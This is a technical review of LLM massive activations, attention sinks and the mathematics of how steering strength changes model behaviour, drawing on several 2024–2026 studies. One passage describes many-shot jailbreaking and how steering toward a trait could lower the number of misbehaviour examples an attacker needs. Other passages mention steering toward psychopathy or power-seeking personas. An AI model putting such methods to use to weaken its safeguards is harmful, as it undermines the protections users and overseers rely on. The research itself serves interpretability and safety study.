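The next normalization layer turns a token with massive activations into nearly the same vector every time. For example, suppose a token in LLaMA2-7B has massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507, and its other 4,094 entries follow a bell curve with a median size of 0.2. The massive activations increase the vector's length from about 19 to about 2,970. Ignoring the learned scaling factors, RMSNorm then rescales the vector to a length of 64. The massive activations become 55 and −32, and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004, compared with 0.67 on a token without massive activations.

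The token's own content therefore drops to less than 1% of its usual strength, the same dilution that a steering vector would cause at a relative strength of about 150. The resulting vector consists almost entirely of two large entries in a fixed ratio. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that different tokens with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B point in nearly identical directions, with cosine similarities close to 1. A probe applied to such a token would mostly pick up the two large entries, which is a reason to leave these tokens out of monitoring.

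A nearly constant vector produces a nearly constant key. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens line up better with this fixed key than with the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the fixed key gets higher scores. Converting scores to attention weights exaggerates the difference. A token whose score is 5 higher than those of 100 other tokens gets about 60% of the attention. A token that attracts so much attention despite having little content is called an attention sink.

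The sink also contributes a nearly constant vector to the head's output. When Sun, Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the two sinks, "Summer" and the first period, contributed almost the same vector to every token. The pattern was very similar for other inputs.

### Why a constant is useful

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so it can't ignore all tokens. It can, however, give most of its weight to a sink, a token that carries almost no information to the head. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this prevents over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too similar. In a model trained with a special token always in first place, removing that token eliminated the sink and greatly reduced performance. In a model trained without one, the first token still became a sink, though a slightly weaker one.

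That result partly conflicts with *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, where any first token formed a sink in models whose tokenizers add a special token. Training differences could explain this, since one experiment fixed the special token's position throughout training and the other used existing models.

If massive activations serve to supply a constant, they shouldn't appear in a model that has another source of constants. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by training versions of GPT-2, including one with an additional learned key and value in every attention head. That version performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations.

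Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained many versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, most of them on 100 billion tokens. They recorded each model's perplexity, largest activation, and sink ratio, which measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
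| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gates that adjust attention output according to the current activation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sinks can exist without massive activations, as they did in the models with extra normalization or a bounded function. The model with gates had few sinks and no very large activations, which suggests that sinks are normally a makeshift way to reduce a head's output. The model trained only on later positions also had few sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads attend mostly to nearby text, which matters most when a model predicts from short contexts.

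The largest activation in the last row's model was ten times the standard model's, yet perplexity was the same. Once a few entries dominate a vector, making them larger hardly changes the normalized result. LLaMA2-7B can't function without massive activations because its trained weights depend on them, but a model with a different design can predict text just as well without any.

### Competing explanations of their origin

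Studies agree that an early feed-forward block is usually the main source of these enormous activations, but they disagree about what triggers them and how many layers contribute.

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced massive activations to the product inside the feed-forward block, before the multiplication by W_down. In Llama-3-8B, they zeroed the five rows of W_gate and of W_up that correspond to the five largest entries of this product. These rows contain about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, but perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.75 to 104.57. When they kept only these rows and zeroed all the others, perplexity rose only to 10.15. Most of this block's contribution to the model therefore seems to come from a few rows that produce massive activations.

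*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the effect to the normalization layer just before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations emerge at layer 7. The first token's larger entries at that layer coincide with unusually large learned scaling factors, so the normalization layer gives this token a much longer vector than the others. The feed-forward block then amplifies it. Shi and colleagues consider the feed-forward block the main driver and think the normalization layer controls how large the result is.

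Their further conclusion, that massive activations come from a single layer across model families, is too general. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks of layers 4 and 5 produce them in Qwen2.5 7B. In models they trained with simpler linear blocks, or with attention in place of all feed-forward blocks, large values built up gradually over several layers and reached only 600 to 700. A sudden jump seems typical of the feed-forward blocks in common use, but large activations can develop without one.

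Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace massive activations to one entry of the feed-forward block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is entry 894 of 2,048. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that entry and less than 2 in every other, while later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in entry 894. To test the entry's role, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value into a chosen entry. The output contained massive activations when they chose entry 894, but not when they chose entry 0 or 1742. They found such an entry in all six models they studied, and it triggers massive activations at large positive values in three models and at large negative values in the other three.

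Their proof shows that as the value x in this entry grows, the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector, which is a weighted sum of columns of W_down. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single column accounts for nearly all of this sum. That column already has the pattern of massive activations, with a few entries much larger than the rest.

Mao and colleagues also challenge Sun, Canziani and colleagues' assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for the tokens concerned. They compared the vectors before and after SiLU in six models and judged that the assumption holds approximately in only one, LLaMA-2-7B, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and the length after SiLU was 81% of the length before. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 0.23 and 16%. A DeepSeek model based on Llama reached 0.92 and 77%, so a somewhat looser cutoff would include it too.

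The criticism affects one step of the earlier account more than its conclusion. Sun, Canziani and colleagues described this step for LLaMA2-7B and noted that details differ in other models. SiLU changes the vector greatly by setting strongly negative numbers to almost zero, but it barely changes strongly positive ones. The growth with x² comes from those positive numbers, so it doesn't require SiLU to leave the whole vector unchanged. Both accounts depend on a direction in the input that the weights amplify, and the gating entry may make up most of that direction. Neither explains why training settles on a particular entry.

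### A link to adversarial robustness

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose another benefit. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to alter the prediction. Their argument uses the linear regions of a ReLU network. The boundary of a unit with weights w and bias b is where it switches on or off, and an activation x lies at a distance of

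|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

from it. A very large entry in x makes w · x large for every unit that gives this entry enough weight. The activation then lies far from all the boundaries, and a small perturbation can't switch any unit on or off.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the idea by setting the largest activations to zero. They measured accuracy, the number of boundaries near each activation, and the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack.

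| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | Four largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | Four at random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | Six largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
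| Pythia 160M | Six at random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

During Pythia 1.4B's training, massive activations grew at about the same time that robustness rose and the number of nearby boundaries fell. The same link appeared in several image classifiers, including some that aren't transformers.

The evidence that massive activations cause the robustness is weaker. Zeroing them also cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0% in the small GPT and by roughly half in Pythia 160M. Predictions from a damaged model may be easier to change for other reasons. The theory also leaves out attention and normalization. In a transformer, normalization limits how far a huge entry can move the block's input from the boundaries, but it also shrinks the rest of the vector, including any perturbation, which could produce robustness in a different way.

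The explanation also fits Pythia and the small GPT better than LLaMA2, because every token in those models has massive activations, so every prediction could benefit, while only a few tokens in LLaMA2 have them. Entries that are large on every token are closer to what Sun, Chen and colleagues call outlier features, so the two studies may partly describe different things under the same name.

### Does strong steering disturb the sinks?

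No one appears to have published measurements of how massive activations or attention sinks change as a model is steered more strongly toward a concept. In the closest experiment, Mao and colleagues ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on ten sentences, replaced a single value, entry 894 at the first token, and measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 at the entry's normal value of 8.8, and it stayed there for every value from −2.5 to 25, nearly three times normal. At −7.5 and below, the share fell to about 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared.

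Pushing the trigger further in its usual direction had no effect on the sink, but a strong push the other way removed much of the sink. A share of 0.46 may mean that little of it remained, because the first token always gives itself all of its attention. Even if the tokens in a ten-token sentence spread their attention evenly, the first would receive an average share of 0.29. A simple threshold also does not fully explain the sink, because the first token remained a sink at values around zero in this entry, where ordinary tokens do not become sinks. Something else in its activation must contribute.

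In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) added steering vectors to the queries in each head instead of to the residual stream. They identified the smallest set of tokens that received 80% of a head's attention, usually fewer than 30 out of about 250. Stronger steering shifted more attention from this set to the other tokens. The set probably includes attention sinks, since they receive so much attention, but the measurements don't separate sinks from tokens with useful content.

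Vectors added to the residual stream can work differently, mostly by changing the content that attention passes on rather than which tokens receive attention. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, a 2026 study of refusal steering, holding the attention patterns fixed at every layer reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. Changes in attention could still cause side effects.

Models can tolerate a moderate disturbance of their sinks. In every layer after massive activations emerge, Shi and colleagues zeroed the entries of the first token's attention input that had the largest scaling factors. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, zeroing 10% of the entries weakened the sink and slightly raised the average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to 64.9. Zeroing all the entries lowered the average to 37.9, but the damage varied by task. Scores on one set of math problems fell only from 43.0 to 38.3,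 and scores on another hardly changed.

Steering should affect a sink differently depending on where the researcher applies it. If a vector has a large enough component along the trigger direction, adding it before massive activations form could prevent them on the first token or create them on ordinary tokens. A vector added afterwards has little effect on the sink's key, because the first token's activation is so large. But it changes the queries of ordinary tokens, which could strengthen or weaken the sink depending on the vector's direction.

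At extreme strengths, a vector added to every token overwhelms even the massive activations. All tokens then have nearly the same key, so attention spreads evenly except for the effects of position. But in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's activation is so large that the added vector would overwhelm the content of ordinary tokens long before the first token lost its distinctive key.

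## How does behavior change as steering gets stronger?

Over a moderate range of strengths, the log-odds of the intended behavior usually change linearly with steering strength, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. At greater strengths the relationship is no longer linear, and on some tests the effect disappears. Three groups of researchers have described this response mathematically. They agree about weak steering but differ about strong steering, partly because each group measured something different.

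### Why a straight line becomes an S-shaped curve

A linear probe, the simplest tool for reading a concept from an activation h, computes the concept's log-odds as w · h + b₀, where w is a list of weights and b₀ is a constant. Adding a steering vector changes the result to

w · (h + αv) + b₀ = (w · h + b₀) + α(w · v).

The last term doesn't contain h, so each unit of steering strength α adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. If the rest of the model responds to the concept as a probe would, the log-odds of the behavior also rise linearly with α.

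The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds x into a probability. If the log-odds of some answer are 2α − 3, its probability rises like this:

| Steering strength α | Log-odds, 2α − 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

The middle step adds 46 percentage points, while the steps before and after it add 22 each. If the log-odds rise by k per unit of steering, the probability p rises at a rate of kp(1 − p). This rate peaks at k/4, when p is 0.5, and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. A rare behavior can therefore seem unaffected by steering at first, then increase quickly and level off, even though its log-odds rise at the same rate throughout.

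The same increase in α also has different effects on prompts with different starting points. Going from α = 0 to α = 1 adds 22 percentage points in this example, but only 4 for a prompt whose log-odds start at −5. Averaging over such prompts flattens the curve, so the average can change gradually even when individual prompts change abruptly. Suppose the log-odds are 2α − 1 for half of the prompts and 2α − 5 for the other half. The average probability still reaches 50% at α = 1.5, but its slope there is 21 percentage points per unit of α instead of 50.

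### Adding steering to examples in the prompt

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested the straight-line relationship on questions about personality. The main experiments used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model read statements and answered Yes or No to whether it would say them. The persona would answer Yes to half of the 1,000 statements and No to the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona by always answering Yes.

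The researchers pushed the models toward each persona by placing up to 128 questions with in-character answers before the real question, and by adding a steering vector at one layer. The vector was the difference between average activations for two contrasting sets of answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked best at layer 12.

To combine the two, Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it were estimating how likely it is that the persona applies. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. In their account, steering changes the starting point and the examples supply the evidence:

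log-odds = kα + b + gN^τ.

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and k is the effect of one unit of steering. The constants g and τ determine how fast evidence accumulates. The exponent τ lies between 0 and 1, because each new example adds less than the one before. In the original paper, this exponent is 1 − α and steering strength is m.

The equation gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than its opposite. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N yields

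N* = (−(kα + b)/g)^(1/τ).

With the invented values k = 2, b = −6, g = 1 and τ = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 36 examples to reach the crossing point, where the probability of the persona's answer is 50%. It needs 16 at α = 1, four at α = 2 and none at α = 3. Steering away from the persona at α = −1 raises the number to 64. Near the crossing point, small changes in steering strength have a large effect on the probability. With 16 examples in the prompt, it is 12% at α = 0, 50% at α = 1 and 88% at α = 2.

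In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of misbehavior until the model misbehaves too. If the equation holds, steering the model modestly toward a trait could greatly reduce the number of examples an attacker needs, and steering it away could increase that number.

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to probabilities averaged over 100 random sequences of examples. They then predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit.

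| Model and task | Correlation between predicted and actual probabilities | Correlation for the crossing point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits the model already tends to show | 0.87 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | – |

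The last task had three possible answers instead of two. The model had to learn from the examples that the labels were swapped, so that "Positive", for instance, now stood for another label. The steering vector pointed from the normal labels to the swapped ones.

These correlations are high partly because most of the predictions were for strengths that lay between ones used in the fit. The researchers left out blocks of neighboring strengths in turn and predicted each block from the rest. The experiments covered 33 strengths from −10 to 10, but the fits used 29, the number that remains after dropping ±5 and ±10. The results are good evidence that one equation describes both methods within the fitted range, but little evidence about what happens beyond it.

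### Outside the valid range, answers return to chance

In Llama-3.1-8B, the S-shaped curve held for strengths between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilistic personas. At larger strengths the log-odds turned back toward zero, so the probability of the persona's answer approached 50%. This happened even when the model was steered toward the persona after many in-character examples, which on their own would have made the persona's answer nearly certain.

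The equation can't produce this reversal, because in a linear relationship stronger steering leads to near certainty. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent belief linearly only within part of its activation space. They limited the main analysis to strengths at which the response kept moving in one direction, so the limits of ±3 and ±1.5 were observed rather than predicted by the theory.

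Weak steering affected narcissism less than the other personas, and the collapse also took stronger steering. Bigelow and colleagues think the model may have a weaker signal for this concept. A shorter steering vector would also explain both findings, because the same α would then give a lower relative strength. For the same reason, the limits don't apply to other vectors or models.

Steering can also fail to change behavior at ordinary strengths. It had no clear effect on the persona answers of phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or angry they were. When the researchers steered one layer with a probe's weights, the change in activations vanished within a few layers and the ratings stayed the same. The ratings did change when they steered a span of layers,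 or when they steered a single layer with a difference between average activations. A direction that can be used to read a concept accurately may thus have almost no effect on the output when added at one layer. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger, which an equation with only one concept and its opposite can't represent.

### Individual tokens rise and then fall

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the probability of Yes or No describes only part of its behavior. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how steering affects each token in their simplified model, which has no intermediate layers or normalization. The model stores one freely chosen vector per context and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the logits.

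One main assumption of the theory is that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The other is that the data has a specific structure: the vocabulary splits into separate concepts of equal size, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and each token has one fixed probability after any context from its own concept and a lower one after any other context.

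The steering vector is again a difference between averages, here over contexts with and without the target concept. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. A token with M = 2 is about e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely when the concept is present. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M the token's log-odds, although it compares one token across two sets of contexts rather than an outcome with its opposite.

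If p(z) is the token's probability before steering, its probability afterwards is

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. Each unit of steering multiplies every token's weight by e^M, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one again. This formula needs only the assumption of perfect training.

Suppose three tokens start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and have M values of 2, 1 and 0. The first two belong to the target concept.

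| α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 0 | Target concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The middle token belongs to the concept, yet as steering gets stronger, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.27 and then falls to 0.19 and 0.09. It first gains probability from the unrelated token, then loses it to the token that steering boosts more.

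A simple rule governs the turning point. The rate at which a token's probability changes is

p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M),

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token gains as long as its M is above the average and loses once the average overtakes it. Steering always raises the average, which in this example goes from 0.4 to 1.02, 1.62 and 1.88. The middle token peaks just before α = 1, when the average reaches its own value of 1. Only tokens with the highest M of all keep rising forever, and only those with the lowest keep falling.

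Under the theory's assumptions, M is positive for tokens in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Unrelated tokens therefore peak at lower strengths, and over some range of strengths most of them are already becoming less likely while several concept tokens are still becoming more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that steering may work best in this range, because the concept is clearly present and the output is not yet reduced to a few words. The peaks shift with the prompt, so no single strength is best for all prompts.

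In tests on real models, the researchers plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. As α increased to that value, most of the probabilities rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. The pattern held when the steering vector was built from only ten pairs of prompts. Choosing tokens by their final rank leaves out the many that had already become unlikely, so these plots don't show how a typical token behaves.

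### The concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve

Adding up the probabilities of the target concept's tokens removes the rise and fall. In the three-token example, the concept's log-odds are −0.85, 0.61, 2.29 and 4.15 at strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3. They increase by similar but unequal steps of 1.45, 1.69 and 1.86. At any strength, the slope is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. Here it approaches 2 as the token with M = 2 comes to hold nearly all of the concept's probability.

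This slope is always positive for the target concept and never exceeds the gap between the largest and smallest M. The probability therefore follows a sigmoid whose horizontal scale is compressed in some places and stretched in others. The straight line of Bigelow and colleagues is the special case where all tokens inside the concept share one M and all tokens outside it share another.

The theorem describes one context at a time. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points this out and tries to measure how far the curve shifts between two settings where a model is used. At very large strengths the comparison becomes meaningless, because the outputs for all contexts converge.

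Most other concepts lose all their probability. The theorem covers concepts that contain no token with the highest or lowest M, and for these it gives the change in average probability, in the limit of strong steering in either direction, as

−(1/s) Σ p(z),

where s is the number of tokens in the concept and the sum runs over them. This is minus the starting value, so the final probability is zero. The explanation that follows the theorem in the paper instead has these concepts returning to their unsteered probability. That is a mistake, since the proof also arrives at zero and a return to the starting point would require a change of zero.

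Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predicted sigmoid on real models by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and using Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as partially verified and "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, erratic when steering was applied at early layers, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models. At some strengths the most likely token was a hyphen or a period, which interrupted the rise.

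The judge caused part of the mismatch. As Gemma 3 1B was steered more strongly toward evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from the judge wrongly counting texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt with examples of what not to count removed much of that rise.

### The loss grows slowly at first

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the increase in cross-entropy on the training data is approximately

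½Vα²,

where V is the variance of M among tokens drawn from the unsteered model's predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model sits at the lowest possible loss. A small step from the bottom of a valley barely changes the height, whichever way it leads.

In the three-token example, V is 0.44, so the predicted increase is 0.22α². The formula for the steered probabilities also gives the exact increase.

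| α | Predicted increase in loss | Exact increase in loss | Probability of the target concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.0022 | 0.0023 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.61 | 0.98 |

Going from α = 0.1 to α = 1 multiplies the gain in the concept's probability by about 12 and the loss by about 125. Weak steering does little damage relative to its benefit because, at small α, the gain is proportional to α and the loss to α². Vectors with a high variance V do the most damage. A vector that changes the relative probabilities of many common tokens has a higher V than one that mainly affects rare words.

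The theorem holds only for α near zero. At large α, the loss in the simplified model grows linearly without limit, by 1.6 per unit of α in this example. In real transformers, normalization makes the loss level off at large α, but the measured curves had the predicted U shape near zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from the U shape that steering always harms overall performance. This follows only for a perfectly trained model and for average loss on its training data. Weak steering could still help on a particular task or in an imperfectly trained model.

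### A straight line multiplied by a decay

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tried to describe the whole curve, including the part where steering stops working. They measured a model's preference for a concept separately from its ability to give a usable answer. For each prompt they took two prepared answers, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. If the model assigns these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

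preference log-odds = log(P₊/P₋),

utility log-odds = log((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)).

Preference compares the two answers with each other, and utility compares both of them with everything else the model might write. Some made-up probabilities show how the measures can separate:

| Steering | P₊ | P₋ | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
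| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| Very strong | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.7 | −5.8 |

In the last row, the model is still twice as likely to produce the answer with the concept as the other answer, although it would almost never produce either. The utility measure also has a weakness. It counts any text other than the two prepared answers as a failure, so a steered model that writes an excellent review in different words gets a low score.

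The experiments used Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with data on psychopathy, power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Preference typically rose linearly at small steering strengths, then curved and finally flattened. Utility was generally highest near α = 0 (no steering) and declined in both directions before stabilizing, though in some cases weak steering raised it slightly. Scaling fine-tuned weight changes in the same way produced curves of similar shape, which suggests that the response isn't specific to steering vectors.

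Xu and colleagues explain the curves with a familiar region of activation space. Training concentrates activations in this region, and the later layers process them reliably only there. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the region. A validity factor D(α) between 0 and 1 stands for how well the later layers can still use the activation:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−n).

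Validity is highest at α₀, L determines how far steering can go before validity drops, and n determines how steeply it drops. Positive and negative steering have separate values of all three. The two log-odds are then

preference = (kα + c)D(α) + b,

utility = uD(α) + w,

where k, c, b, u and w are further constants. Preference contains a term that grows with α, because the vector points along the concept. Utility has no such term, on the assumption that the vector doesn't point along any direction for usefulness, so only the loss of validity affects it.

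The earlier example, 2α − 3, shows what the decay does to a straight line. Let α₀ = 0, L = 16, n = 1 and b = 0.

| α | Probability without decay | D(α) | Log-odds with decay | Probability with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.39 | 2.73 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2.34 | 0.91 |
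| 100 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The two probability curves look alike up to α = 3, and a researcher who stopped there could easily conclude that both are plain sigmoids. By α = 100, one has reached certainty and the other is close to chance.

The same formula can fit a collapse, a plateau or a slow rise in preference, depending on n. At large α, the product of kα and D(α) is roughly proportional to α^(1 − 2n), so it falls toward zero if n is above 1/2, approaches a constant if n is exactly 1/2, and keeps growing slowly if n is below 1/2.

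When α₀ = 0, n = 1/2 and L is the squared ratio of the activation's length to the vector's, D(α) equals 1/√(1 + r²). This is the share of the original content that remains after a perpendicular vector is added at relative strength r and the result is normalized. A probe placed after the normalization layer would therefore follow the preference equation even if the model had no familiar region. A fitted n well above 1/2 would suggest that something besides normalization is reducing the effect.

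### How well does the decay model fit?

For steering vectors, the preference equation explained between 93% and 99% of the variance on every dataset, and the utility equation between 97% and 99%. But the preference equation has nine adjustable constants, six of them in D(α), and many formulas with that many constants would fit such smooth curves well. The equations also allow preference and utility to have different decay curves, so good fits don't show that a single loss of validity drives both.

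A harder test is to fit the constants on one set of prompts and predict the curve on another. The next table gives R², the share of variance explained, for preference when the steering vector is a difference between averages, the kind all three groups used. A negative value means the prediction was worse than a flat line at the average.

| Model and data | Fitted to training prompts | Same constants on test prompts | Fitted again to test prompts |
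|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | 0.97 | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, AxBench | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, power-seeking | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, AxBench | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The shape of the fitted curves carries over to new prompts more reliably than their constants do. Fits for fine-tuned weights carried over less well than fits for steering vectors. Of the 42 preference curves across all methods, nine had a negative R² on test prompts, the lowest being −12.03, and only one of the nine came from a steering vector. The AxBench test sets had only eight prompts per concept, which probably explains some of the poor fits. Xu and colleagues conclude that the curves generalize well, which is fair for most steering vectors but overstates the results for weight changes.

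The familiar region remains a hypothesis, because D(α) comes from fitting the model's answers, not from measuring how far activations are from those in training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the region may be less orderly in very large or diverse models. They also acknowledge that they tested mainly attributes such as sentiment and style, not long conversations or multi-step reasoning.

### Where the accounts part ways

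When steering is weak, log-odds rise almost linearly with α in all three accounts. If D(α) is close to 1, the preference equation reduces to Bigelow and colleagues' equation with a fixed number of examples. The accounts begin to differ as α grows.

| Account | What it describes | Strong steering | Where it stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues | Yes or No answers to persona questions | Near certainty | Beyond ±3 or ±1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, where answers return to chance |
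| Taimeskhanov and colleagues, simplified model | Probabilities of all tokens | Certainty for the tokens with the highest M | Where normalization and later layers matter |
| Xu and colleagues | Two prepared answers per prompt | A plateau, a collapse or slow growth, depending on n | On new prompts that need different constants |

The first two accounts derive the curve from assumptions about how models represent concepts, and they fail where those assumptions don't hold. The decay model covers a wider range but explains less, because its constants are fitted to the curve it describes. None of the three predicts the strength at which an untested vector will stop working.

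### Chance on one test, concept words on another

Under extreme steering, persona answers fall back to 50%, as if the concept had disappeared, while free text fills with words for the concept. These seemingly opposite results can both occur because a strongly steered transformer gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt.

Suppose the model answers Yes with probability q to every question, after rescaling so that Yes and No sum to one. The persona's answer is Yes to half of the questions and No to the other half, so the average probability of matching the persona is

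½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

The result is 50% whatever q is, so a model that answers Yes 99% of the time gets the same score as one that picks at random. A return to chance may therefore mean only that the answers no longer depend on the questions, not that the model has become uncertain or that the concept has left its activations. The average can't distinguish these cases, but the probabilities for individual questions would.

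A judge of free text usually doesn't require an answer to fit the question. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for example, told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A model that writes "terror" after every prompt passes this test, so the measured probability of the concept can stay high after the text has become useless.

Stricter scoring gives a different curve for the same kind of steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and scored how well each text expressed a trait. Scores rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths, then fell as coherence dropped. Personality traits and harmful behaviors peaked early, but a minority of traits, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

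The paired answers of Xu and colleagues would behave in yet another way. If every token has a fixed probability q(t) regardless of what precedes it, the preference log-odds are

Σ log q(t) over the answer with the concept − Σ log q(t) over the answer without it.

This number depends only on the words in the two answers and their lengths, so it stays constant as steering gets stronger. It is usually positive if the first answer has more of the favored words and the answers are similar in length. The flat end of a preference curve may therefore reflect the vocabulary of the prepared answers more than any remaining understanding of the prompt.

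## Why do pushes of equal size have such different effects?

Pushes with the same relative strength can have very different effects, because the layers after the edit amplify some directions and suppress others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations toward many directions. Rotating toward the most responsive directions changed next-token probabilities up to about 70 times as much as rotating toward the least responsive.

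The effect of a push also depends on the activation it starts from. An ordinary activation usually lies in an activation plateau, a region within which changes to the activation barely affect the output. A push that goes just far enough to leave the plateau can change the output abruptly.

### Plateaus and their boundaries

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, studied these plateaus in GPT-2 small. They took the last token of short web texts and rotated its activation after the first layer toward a random direction, keeping its length constant. They measured the KL divergence between the new and original next-token probabilities, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which is how far adding a perpendicular vector with r = 0.84 turns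 an activation. When they started from artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

KL divergence makes plateaus look flatter than they are. It grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so even a steady change looks flat at first. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a step-shaped KL curve by moving the final layer's activation along a straight line, with no later layers to create a plateau. When they measured the distance between late-layer activations instead, the curves started with a gentle slope and then rose steeply.

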